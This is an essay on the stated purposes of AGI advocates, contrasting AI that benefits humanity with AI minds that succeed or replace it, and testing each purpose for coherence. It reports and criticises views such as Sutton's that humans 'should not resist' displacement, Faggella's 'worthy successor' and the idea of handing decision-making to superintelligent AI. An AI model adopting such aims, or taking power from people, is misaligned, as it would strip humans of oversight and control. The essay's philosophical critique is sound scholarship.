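OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Most people live on what they or their relatives earn, so such systems could remove the main way they now share in economic growth. The charter also says OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI, so the mission doesn't require OpenAI to build it first.

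OpenAI has since restated its aims. According to Gioino (2026), it dropped the reference to safety from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business, but kept its promise to benefit everyone. Euronews (2026) found that the new principles OpenAI published in April put less emphasis on artificial general intelligence than its charter had. *Our Principles* warns that a few companies could end up controlling superintelligence, and says OpenAI would rather put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. In June, OpenAI (2026) listed "universal prosperity" among its principles, meaning a future in which everyone can have an excellent life.

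The June wording is a stronger promise than the mission. If AI made its owners trillions of dollars and everyone else ten dollars each, it would have benefited all of humanity, but hardly anyone would call that universal prosperity. Giving people access to AI isn't enough for universal prosperity either, because someone who has lost a job to AI doesn't get the wages back by being able to use the same system.

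Amodei is more specific but less confident about poor countries. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years, and says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI did little for them. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000. At 20 percent a year it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's present level would take the full decade. The East Asian economies he takes as a precedent grew by about 10 percent a year.

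Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have most reason to want superintelligence soon, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. His argument holds only if they receive the treatments that superintelligence makes possible. A poor woman with five years to live gains nothing from a cure that takes ten years to reach her country, but she faces the same risk of extinction as everyone else. Bostrom leaves most questions about distribution out of his paper, so his argument is incomplete.

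New medicines often become cheap, and governments can pay for them, but providing people with an income is harder. Amodei expects people to keep useful jobs for a while, because they can concentrate on whatever AI does badly. In the long run he thinks AI will be so good and so cheap that the present economy will stop making sense. He mentions a universal basic income as part of a possible answer but admits nobody has worked out a good one. The human-benefit view therefore depends on a political settlement that its advocates haven't designed, and by then workers may have lost much of their power to demand one.

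### If machines do everything better

Good predicted in 1959 that people would no longer need to work. An advocate can present this as a benefit if all of this goes well, but people also want to be useful. One Anthropic employee said that on days when the company's AI works well, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters".

Amodei doesn't think this will be a serious problem. Hardly anyone is the best in the world at anything, and people still enjoy cycling up mountains and playing video games. He believes meaning comes mostly from other people.

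In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes losing the need to work from what he sees as a deeper problem, losing the need to make any effort at all. Retired people still exercise to stay healthy, study to learn and tidy the house to have it clean. In what he calls a solved world, a pill could keep them fit, a machine could put knowledge directly into their brains, and robots could clean the house. Machines might even bring up children better than their parents could. Many leisure activities would then lose their point, because people do them partly for results they could get without trying.

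Bostrom thinks other kinds of purpose would survive. People can adopt artificial purposes, as players do in a game. If the purpose is to climb a mountain on foot, taking a helicopter doesn't achieve it. Some natural purposes would also survive because it matters who does something. A machine can't keep your promise to do something yourself, and a friend may want a song from you even though a machine would sing it better. People could also enjoy pleasure, beauty and one another's company without a further purpose.

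In "Fun Theory", a series of essays he wrote in 2008 and 2009, Yudkowsky considered what machines should leave for people to do, whereas Bostrom asks what is left for people when machines do everything. Yudkowsky wanted a future with harder and more interesting challenges, in which people keep learning and live by their own strength. A superintelligence could change the background rules, for example by preventing the worst disasters, and let people solve the remaining problems themselves. He criticized the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels, because its vast artificial Minds make all the important decisions and overshadow the humans. Amodei uses the same society to illustrate the values he hopes will win.

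Haggstrom suspects that most readers will react to Bostrom's scenarios with "yuck". A better objection than disgust is that a surgeon whose skill saved lives may not feel that a difficult game replaces her work, since nobody dies if she loses. Yudkowsky's proposal keeps more of the stakes, but they are hard to justify. If the superintelligence would always step in before anything terrible happened, people would know that their struggles were partly staged. If it wouldn't, it would be letting them suffer to keep life interesting, and no decent doctor would withhold a cure to give her colleagues something to work on.

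The philosopher Bernard Williams made an argument in 1973 that counts against both. He thought that someone who lived long enough would run out of projects that gave her a reason to go on living. She would either become bored or change so much that surviving no longer gave her what she had wanted from it. Bostrom can reply that technology could remove boredom, and Yudkowsky that people could keep growing into new interests, but both replies rely on the kind of change that worried Williams. His argument is about lives of hundreds of years, however, so it doesn't apply to preventing early deaths like that of Kurzweil's father, who died at 57.

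Alzheimer's is still worth curing despite these objections, since people lose their purposes much more thoroughly to the disease than they would to AI. But the system that Amodei expects to cure it could also do most other work. To get the cures and still have things that need doing, people would have to decide where not to use the system, and keep to that decision when using it would be easier.

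## The second stated purpose: minds that succeed us

Supporters of the successor view think AI progress is worthwhile because of the minds it will produce, even if people benefit little from it. They disagree about whether those minds would replace people or develop from them, and about what would make the minds good, so an objection to one version of the view may not apply to the others.

### Kurzweil's waking universe

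Kurzweil sees the history of the universe as the evolution of patterns of information. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, he divides it into stages according to what carries the most advanced patterns:

| Epoch | What carries the information |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
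| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Technology that includes the methods of biology |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

In Kurzweil's account, each epoch produces the next, as DNA produced brains and brains produced computers. He told Big Think that we are well into the fourth epoch. He says the singularity begins in the fifth, when people merge with their machines. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and rearranges "dumb" matter to compute as well as physics allows. He calls this the ultimate destiny of the universe.

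In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he says that human intelligence will overcome the blind forces of cosmology, though not necessarily in a biological form. He sees the minds that would fill the universe as what people had turned into, rather than as their replacements.

The six epochs describe where information is, so they don't explain why the sixth would be better than the fourth. Suppose machines turned the galaxy into computers that did nothing but look for cleverer ways to calculate pi. This might take enormous intelligence, but few people would think it a good reason to use up the planets. Kurzweil could answer that he expects technology to exceed the best human traits, including emotional and moral ones. But then the sixth epoch would be good because of those traits, not because of the computing, and he would have to show that the two spread together. He admits that the singularity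 will also make people better at acting on their destructive inclinations.

### Moravec's heirs

Moravec expects machines to take our place. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his remark that our genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves". In his account, genes produced brains that can pass on knowledge without them, and those brains will produce machines that don't need genes. He thought people should welcome this, because the machines would be the children of our minds. In a 1999 book that Kurzweil quotes, Moravec called the robots of the 2040s our "evolutionary heirs" and expected them to learn our skills and share our goals and values.

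Adoption shows why the idea is attractive. Adopted children get their language, skills and family stories from parents whose DNA they don't share, and they are no less those parents' children. Machines that learned everything we had to teach might be our heirs in much the same way.

Language models have made this comparison stronger. In Arena's *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Lily Davis points out that developers train today's AI on nearly everything people have written, from great novels to careless tweets, so its successors may not be alien minds. She compares people who build AI to immigrants at Ellis Island, who gave up their old cultures hoping their children would have better lives.

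But a model can learn to write well about grief from what people have written, without grieving or caring whether anyone else does. Moravec assumed that the machines would share our values, which developers don't yet know how to guarantee. The comparison also leaves out the children people already have. The immigrants at Ellis Island made sacrifices for their own sons and daughters, but a machine that displaced humanity would displace everyone's children too.

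*Why I am not a successionist* contrasts human evolution from apes, through an unbroken line of parents and children, with an imagined takeover by another species. Chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. The paper argues that the chimps would have lost something that the llamas' good behaviour didn't make up for. Moravec could reply that the llamas learned nothing from the chimps, while AI learns almost everything from us. The example is therefore a better argument against successors that inherit nothing from us than against the heirs he hoped for.

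### Sutton's argument from inevitability

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), makes the most explicit argument. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession follows from four premises:

1. No government or organization can impose a single view of how to run the world.
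2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass either to AI or to people whom AI has augmented.

For this to be inevitable, every premise has to be nearly certain. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four being true would be only 41 percent. The fourth seems the weakest. It fits humans and other animals fairly well, but the cleverest people rarely run countries or own the most property. The first is true, but countries with no common government have still agreed to give up some technologies, such as the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

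Patel accepted all four premises but didn't share Sutton's attitude, since people can accept a forecast without welcoming it. Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming succession. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he thinks building one would be a great success. He also thinks it would be a turning point for the universe, which has so far gone from dust to stars to planets with life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but designed minds would have that understanding, so they could change themselves and design others. He thinks we should be proud of starting this and can choose whether to see the machines as our offspring or be horrified by them.

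Patel replied that calling them offspring settles very little. He said that the Nazis were human, yet nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis, and that a Russian fed up with the tsar should have asked what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor, that most people have never had much influence anyway, and that we should avoid the "entitlement" of thinking the future must suit us because we were here first.

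A poor record is a reason to want something better, but it doesn't show that AI would be better. People can also care about the future without thinking that they own it. If succession is unavoidable, trying to prevent it would waste effort, and people should instead try to influence what kind of successor they get. That supports Patel's proposal to give AI good values, as parents try to do with their children, more than it supports celebrating. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary, which means people could refuse it. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement, which Truthdig quotes, that "we should not resist" succession even though the machines might "displace us from existence".

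### The physics of effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and whose members want technology to advance as fast as possible. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posts as "Beff Jezos" and set out its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. According to *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathetic account, his company Extropic has raised $14.1 million to build AI hardware based on thermodynamics.

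Verdon starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", in which matter that receives energy from outside can rearrange itself to absorb and spread more of it. He concludes that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it into entropy (roughly, energy spread out too thinly to use). He treats life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective ways to do this. He therefore argues that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilization grow and letting intelligence move out of biological bodies.

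The theorem he relies on compares a process with the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is very unlikely to reverse, which is why nobody sees a broken egg reassemble itself. But the equation doesn't mean that whatever produces the most entropy is the most likely to happen.

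Suppose one process produces 20 units of entropy, measured in multiples of k, and has a one-in-a-trillion chance of running backwards. Its forward chance is about 1 in 2,000. Another produces only 5 units but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of running backwards, so its forward chance is about 15 percent. The second is about 300 times as likely to happen, although it produces a quarter of the entropy. The outcome also depends on how easily matter can get from one arrangement to another, which England's equations allow for.

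Producing entropy doesn't require intelligence either. A kilogram of firewood that burns in an hour gives off about 4,000 watts, while a human body gives off about 1.5 watts per kilogram. Verdon could reply that a fire soon burns out, whereas an intelligent civilization could eventually capture the output of whole stars. But stars give off their energy whether or not anyone captures it. Machines surrounding the sun that absorbed its light and gave off waste heat at room temperature would increase the entropy of that energy about twentyfold, but so would a shell of dust at the same temperature.

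Thermodynamics permits intelligence, and natural selection has favoured it in some places, but neither fact makes more intelligence good. One reader answered Verdon's notes with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Verdon could object that curing her would better serve a growing civilization, but then his reason would be the good of civilization, not physics.

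His wording hides this change. Early in the notes, he says that matter turns free energy into entropy, but when he describes what people should do, he says that civilization turns free energy into "utility". His physics is about producing entropy, whereas people might want utility. He also supports free markets with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which he takes to mean that a population adapts faster when its members vary more in fitness. But in biology, fitness means leaving more descendants, so the theorem also applies to antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

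Supporters sometimes answer that nobody can fight the universe. If that means the growth of intelligence can't be stopped, it doesn't require a movement to promote it. But Verdon fears that regulation could stop it, and in that case people have a choice and need a reason for what they choose.

Verdon may have a better reason than the physics. A defender in the LessWrong discussion of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, and that he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That is a recognizable moral view, but it makes consciousness the thing to increase, so a growing civilization would be good only if it contained more consciousness. Someone can also support much of e/acc's programme, such as lighter regulation and cheaper energy, purely because it would help people.

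### What would make a successor worthy

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who runs an interview series on what should come after humanity, approves only of a worthy successor. According to an article that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, he defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and to keep creating new kinds of value, including kinds that people can't imagine. He calls this creative capacity "potentia". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes the term to mean something like the spark of life.

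Faggella's version is the most defensible because it allows for failure. A machine that took over and then did nothing worthwhile would not be a worthy successor. Others have proposed similar tests. In his interview with Faggella, *Martin Rees*, the astronomer Martin Rees makes stepping aside depend on whether the machines are conscious. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?*, also wants them to be distinct individuals, and to have art, philosophy and curiosity for their own sake. He notes that even a machine that cared only about making paperclips would study physics, but it would have no use for music.

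These conditions are needed because intelligence is mainly the ability to achieve goals, and its value depends on the goals, so a clever torturer is worse than a stupid one. Complexity is also a poor measure of value, since random noise is the most complex thing there is by one standard definition. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, argues that the word "superhuman" leaves out what matters most about being human. That seems right if the word refers only to how well a system does its tasks. Faggella could accept her point and say that his successor must have those qualities too.

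Potentia is harder to assess. If its value lies in experiences that we might one day understand, it extends what people already care about. If nobody could ever understand it, we could not tell a worthy successor from a worthless one. Someone might also "gladly prefer" a machine because it was very good at persuading people.

Consciousness matters most, because if the successors felt nothing, nobody would be there to enjoy what they built. Beff Jezos says there is no need to worry about such "zombies". He thinks consciousness appears once intelligence is complex enough, and that unconscious minds would lose out in evolution. He gives no evidence for either claim. Chess programs became much better than people at chess without any sign of consciousness, and competition would tend to remove consciousness if it used energy without improving performance. Consciousness might come with general intelligence,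 but researchers have no agreed test for it. Asking the machines wouldn't settle the matter, because a model that has learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

Even someone who cared only about the successors should want to find out whether they could feel anything before they replace humans. A supporter might still defend the gamble by multiplying value by probability. If a universe of conscious machines would be a thousand times as good as a human future, and a universe of unconscious ones would be worth nothing, this method would favor replacement whenever the chance of consciousness was above one in a thousand. But it assumes that people have to choose now, and Bostrom's point that a delay would lose very little of such a long future applies here too.

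### Whether preferring humans is prejudice

Supporters often reply that wanting humans to remain is a bias in favour of our own species. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" in an argument about AI. Beff Jezos compares attachment to the human form to the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. He adds that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had been afraid of evolving into something else.

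The charge of speciesism rests on a serious argument. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous by arguing that pain matters equally whichever species feels it. If AI systems can suffer, their suffering should count as much as ours. That would entitle them to equal consideration, but not to replace us. Ranking minds by intelligence is closer to what Singer was criticizing, since people have long used animals' lower intelligence as an excuse for treating them badly. As for evolution, Neanderthals would have been right to fear *Homo sapiens*, even though the outcome was good for us.

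Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans more directly in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who came to manage the Earth and concluded that it would be better off without humans. He thought someone could reasonably refuse to help the aliens without first proving that humans were more valuable, and that the question left would be "Which side are you on?"

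A racist could ask the same question, so loyalty alone isn't enough. The important difference is that racism harms people who already exist and have the same claims as anyone else, whereas deciding not to build a successor doesn't harm it, because it never exists. People who think we should create as much happiness as possible will disagree, because they see a future that never happens as an enormous loss. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether beings who may never exist have a claim on us. Once conscious AI systems did exist, they would have claims of their own and might deserve a share of the future, but that is no reason to give them all of it.

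### The "biological bootloader" and its critics

In August 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In April 2025 he repeated the forecast but did not say he hoped it was wrong. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) treated the later post as a sign of how far the philosopher Nick Land's ideas had spread in Silicon Valley. Verdon credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

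Both posts were predictions, and the first was clearly worried. On 5 October 2026 Musk went further, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk did describe the spread of superintelligence as a success, but he didn't say in the post that humans should disappear.

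Davis turns the metaphor into an account of the meaning of life, arguing that "man evolved to mine the silicon". She writes that a finch's beak has the purpose of cracking nuts although nobody designed it, so humanity could have the purpose of building superintelligence. The comparison fails. Finches have such beaks because cracking nuts helped their ancestors survive, but no human ancestor survived by building AI, and evolution doesn't plan ahead. Davis herself cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection that if aliens had bred us for food, few people would accept this as the meaning of their lives. Her better suggestion is that greater minds might find a meaning in the universe that we can't, though people could still be there to learn about it.

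The view attracted much more attention in 2025 and 2026. Faggella held a symposium on it in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price about the AI industry's "cheerful apocalyptics." Not everyone at such symposia agrees with Faggella. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told a Worthy Successor symposium that he wanted AI to be just a tool for human flourishing.

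In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres objects that the usual label is too narrow. Many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by AI but still want posthumans to take over from our species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Kurzweil is the obvious example, and his version avoids some of the objections to Moravec's. But people who don't want to be transformed might not see much difference between the two.

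Evidence on how many AI researchers hold the successor view is poor, and the two accounts cited here are impressions from people who know the community rather than survey results. *Why I am not a successionist* reports the impression that a large part of the AI safety community would endorse replacement by a sufficiently good AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks the position isn't common, although she has overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better took their place.

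Teslo thinks a different view, "handoverism", is much more widespread. Its supporters want humanity to survive but to let a benevolent AI direct its future. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports this. The estimate doesn't show how many would accept extinction, since a handover could leave everyone alive and well looked after, and its supporters may want it mainly for people's sake.

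The two views became mixed up in November 2026, when Axios published Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* (2026) summarizes the report as saying that some Anthropic employees believed people would eventually hand decision-making to superintelligent AI, and in certain circumstances should. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang also warned against giving up human control, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Williams doubts Amodei's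 denial because of Amodei's earlier writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements. But even if Williams is right, Amodei would be supporting handover, not the replacement of humanity.

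## Whether the stated purposes are coherent

People who want AI to serve humanity and people who want it to be humanity's successor disagree about values, but either purpose could be coherent. A purpose is incoherent when even someone who fully shared it couldn't use it to decide what to do.

### What coherence requires

In 1961 President Kennedy set the United States the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. His goal met four conditions:

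- He could state it clearly enough to rule some outcomes out.
- Its parts didn't conflict, or people could tell which part would give way.
- The means served the goal.
- Everyone could tell whether the country had reached it.

A landing in 1971 would have been a failure. Speed and safety did conflict, but after a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA put safety first and flew no crews for more than twenty months.

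Most worthwhile purposes are vaguer than this. Parents want their children to have good lives and can't define a good life, but they can recognize many bad ones, which is enough to guide them. A purpose can also be coherent and still be wicked or hopeless. A plan to poison a reservoir could meet all four conditions, and so could a plan based on a false forecast. A critic can therefore be right to hate an advocate's purpose even if it is coherent.

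### Better at what, and for whom

"Improvement" is a goal only once someone says what the system should get better at and who should benefit. Making a safe harder to open is better for its owner and worse for a burglar, but it is also worse for the owner if she forgets the combination. The usual terms for the end goal don't make this much clearer. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions of AGI are "all over the map", from human-level intelligence to a new form of life. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* calls its own working definition of intelligence "a bit vague".

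A more precise definition exists, but it doesn't supply a goal either. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence as

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) · V

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

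The formula takes the reward in each environment as given. One environment might reward an agent for curing patients and another for poisoning them. If the two are equally simple, skill at poisoning adds as much to the agent's score as skill at curing. Ord points out that growth looks different on different scales, but this problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the scale.

Advocates can reply that intelligence helps with almost any goal, so a civilization that hasn't agreed on its goals can still sensibly get smarter, just as someone who doesn't know what career she wants can sensibly save money. This is a good reason to want intelligence as a means. But saving makes sense because the money will be hers. A smarter machine is useful to whoever sets its goals, and if it has goals of its own, its intelligence serves those.

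The reply also doesn't establish how much is worth giving up for more intelligence. Saving a tenth of a salary for an unknown purpose is prudent, but going hungry to save half of it is not, and nobody can work out a sensible amount without some idea of what the money is for. Pursuing an intelligence explosion that might kill everyone means taking a very large risk to gain something generally useful.

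Advocates who value AI for its benefits to humans can say what the intelligence is for. Amodei, for example, names diseases and even gives percentages. The objection is strongest against people who treat more intelligence as good in itself, as Kurzweil seems to when he describes the universe waking up.

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the vagueness is a safety problem. According to the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific use, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, that without a defined purpose, developers can't design tests to find out what a system should and shouldn't do.

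General-purpose things can be tested, so the argument is too strong if it means they can't. A hospital can't test a new doctor on every future patient, but it can examine her on a sample of cases and forbid certain acts. AI developers can likewise test a general system for particular uses and check that it refuses to help with weapons. But someone first has to decide what would count as failing, and "better at everything" doesn't define that.

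Jaiswal adds that a lack of intelligence isn't the only reason hunger and climate change persist. If she is right, cleverer machines won't achieve some of the goals of the human-benefit view, because they won't make governments cooperate. But her objection depends on facts about hunger and politics, so evidence could refute it.

### Promising what nobody can predict

At 17, Yudkowsky announced his first essay on the singularity to an email list. He wrote in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) that the essay explained why discussing life after the singularity was futile and offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

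The claim that nobody can know anything about life after the singularity doesn't fit with confidence that it will be worth reaching, let alone worth hurrying towards. In a 1998 message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled reading Vinge's remark that extrapolation breaks down at the singularity. He first thought that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. To get from the first thought to the second, he also had to believe that whatever came after the singularity would be good.

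He soon stopped treating the horizon as complete. By the end of 1998 he had published *Singularity Analysis*, a page of "educated guesses" about life after the singularity. Anyone who wants to promise benefits or warn of disaster also has to treat the horizon as incomplete, since a complete one would hide both.

The usual reply is that people can foresee the result of a chess game without foreseeing the moves. A player who lets a grandmaster finish her game can expect to win, but only if the grandmaster wants her to win.

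Suppose a stranger takes over her game, and she isn't sure whether he wants her to win or to lose. Let p be the chance that he wants her to win, and a the chance that he gets whichever result he wants. Leaving out draws, her chance of winning is

p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − a).

| Chance he wants her to win | Coin-flip skill (a = 50%) | Strong (a = 90%) | Perfect (a = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 82% | 90% |
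| 70% | 50% | 66% | 70% |
| 30% | 50% | 34% | 30% |

As the stranger's skill rises, her chance of winning gets closer to the chance that he is on her side. More skill therefore helps her only if he is probably on her side, and otherwise hurts her. The chess reply gives no reason for optimism about superintelligence until someone has evidence about the system's aims. With that evidence, an advocate could promise good results without being able to describe them, much as a patient can trust a surgeon.

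Davis replies differently in her Arena essay, arguing that many of the most meaningful human pursuits have led to futures that were unpredictable, strange and unexpectedly wonderful. That is true of having children and of much of science. But she picks the examples after seeing how they turned out, and a list of unexpectedly terrible futures would also be long. Most past risks also left someone around to correct the mistakes.

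Amodei's version of the human-benefit view mostly avoids the problem of promising benefits from a future no one can predict. He doesn't expect the transformation to be unpredictable, and people will recognize a benefit such as fewer deaths from cancer. Advocates who expect a much stranger future have to either promise less or explain how they know what it will bring.

### If it will happen anyway

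People can have the purpose of bringing something about only if their choices affect whether it happens, which is why nobody's purpose is to make the sun rise. So an advocate who says that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does can look forward to it, but can't coherently claim to be bringing it about. Sutton and some effective accelerationists face this problem.

O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, thinks talk of inevitability may also help bring AGI about, because so many people act on it. He calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". Executives describe AGI as if it were a natural force, which hides the decisions and investments that make it more likely. Journalists report each new model as a step towards it, often relying on the companies themselves. Investors then put in money because AGI seems near, researchers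 go where the money is, and governments hold off on regulation so as not to handicap their own companies. This leaves less money and fewer researchers for other kinds of AI research.

This is his best argument, because a forecast that comes true only if people act on it describes something they could have prevented. His evidence about motives is weaker. He writes that since the mid-twentieth century researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, and that the date keeps slipping. He thinks the date is useful because it is near enough to justify investment and far enough away to put off accountability. Many forecasts did slip, but people often make honest mistakes about difficult technology. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029 for more than twenty years, and the companies now set deadlines only a year or two away, which makes accountability harder to put off.

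The best defence of advocates is that an event can be inevitable while its details are not. Winter comes every year, but people can still decide how much firewood to store. Someone who thinks superintelligence is certain might still try to make it safer, make it arrive sooner or spread its benefits more widely. These purposes are coherent, but they concern how and when superintelligence arrives and leave open whether it should.

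Advocates don't always separate predicting the singularity from arguing for it. In an exchange with Bostrom in December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, though people might get run over trying to slow it down. He also insisted that delay would always make things worse. These claims are consistent if people can change when the singularity happens but not whether it happens. Bostrom answered that going faster might be a good rule of thumb, but that people should take as many precautions as they had time for. Once both granted that choices affected the outcome, they could argue about which choices were best.

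"Inevitable" can also mean either that superintelligence will arrive whatever any single company does or that it will arrive whatever all of them do. The first might be true even if the second is false, just as one voter almost never decides an election although the voters together always do. Most company leaders can defend only the first claim, which gives each of them a reason to keep going whether or not superintelligence is worth having.

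### Racing against rivals

The claim that others will build superintelligence anyway explains why someone might want to build it first. That reason would disappear if everyone else stopped, so it can't explain why anyone should build superintelligence at all. When each company points to its rivals, they all have a reason to race, though possibly none of them wants superintelligence.

O'Sullivan says companies justify their speed by pointing to Chinese developers, to Meta's release of open models without proper safeguards, or to some unknown group that might make the next breakthrough. In his words, "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness." He doesn't believe the companies' concern is sincere, and says the competition is about profit.

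Even if he is wrong about that, the reasoning can fail by its own standard. Suppose a careless laboratory working alone would build superintelligence with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and a careful one working alone would do it with a 10 percent risk. If both compete, they hurry, which adds 10 percentage points to each risk. If the careful laboratory has an even chance of finishing first, the total risk is half of 20 percent plus half of 40 percent, which is 30 percent, the same as if it had stayed out. With a 70 percent chance of finishing first, it would reduce the risk to 26 percent. Someone who joins a race to make it safer therefore needs a good estimate of how much their joining will speed up the others.

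The best reply is that keeping a dangerous technology out of worse hands is a real purpose. Physicists who feared a German atomic bomb had a good reason to work on an American one. One way to check whether a rival is actually why people do such work is to see whether they stop when the rival is no longer a threat. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany wouldn't have a bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. Nearly everyone else stayed, so they either had other reasons from the start or acquired some along the way.

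Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. A company in Rotblat's position ought to say this, but nobody has yet been able to find out whether Anthropic would do it. A company that would stop has a coherent defensive purpose, but it isn't a singularity advocate, because it thinks only that superintelligence would be worse if somebody else built it. If a company would carry on after its rivals had stopped, it must have some other purpose, such as cures or money, and ought to defend that one.

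### Serving people and replacing them

OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity makes no sense if humanity is gone. A single plan can't be meant to both serve and replace the same people at the same time.

Advocates can avoid the contradiction in several ways. People might live long, happy lives and choose not to have children. They might merge with machines, as Kurzweil expects, so that serving people and creating their successors become the same project. Or people and machines might share the universe. People could keep the sun, and machines could take the other stars in the Milky Way, which has at least a hundred billion.

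These combinations are coherent, but most of them work only when the two purposes don't compete. They can compete over risk. Suppose one design for superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone but would almost certainly lead to a magnificent machine civilization, while another is safe for people but would take fifty years longer and might never lead to machine successors. Someone who wants both outcomes has to decide which matters more. If a movement never settles this, its supporters will agree only until they have to make such a choice.

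In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) writes that "our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors." This combines two very different aims. If people become their successors, they are still there to enjoy the result, but if they merely create them, they may not be.

A year later Yudkowsky was calling the singularity humanity's best chance of survival. Yet in December 1998, when Bostrom suggested making sure superintelligences would be kind to humans, Yudkowsky had replied that this would be immoral. He could move between these positions because he expected a superintelligence to find out what was right and then do it. On this view, the machine would protect people if human survival was right, and otherwise people shouldn't want to survive.

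The view that AI progress should benefit humans contains a smaller conflict, between freeing people from effort and leaving them something worth doing. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is about this conflict. Supporters of the view can resolve it by deciding what machines should leave to people, but that option isn't open to someone who expects the machine to decide everything.

### Leaving the purpose for the machine to find

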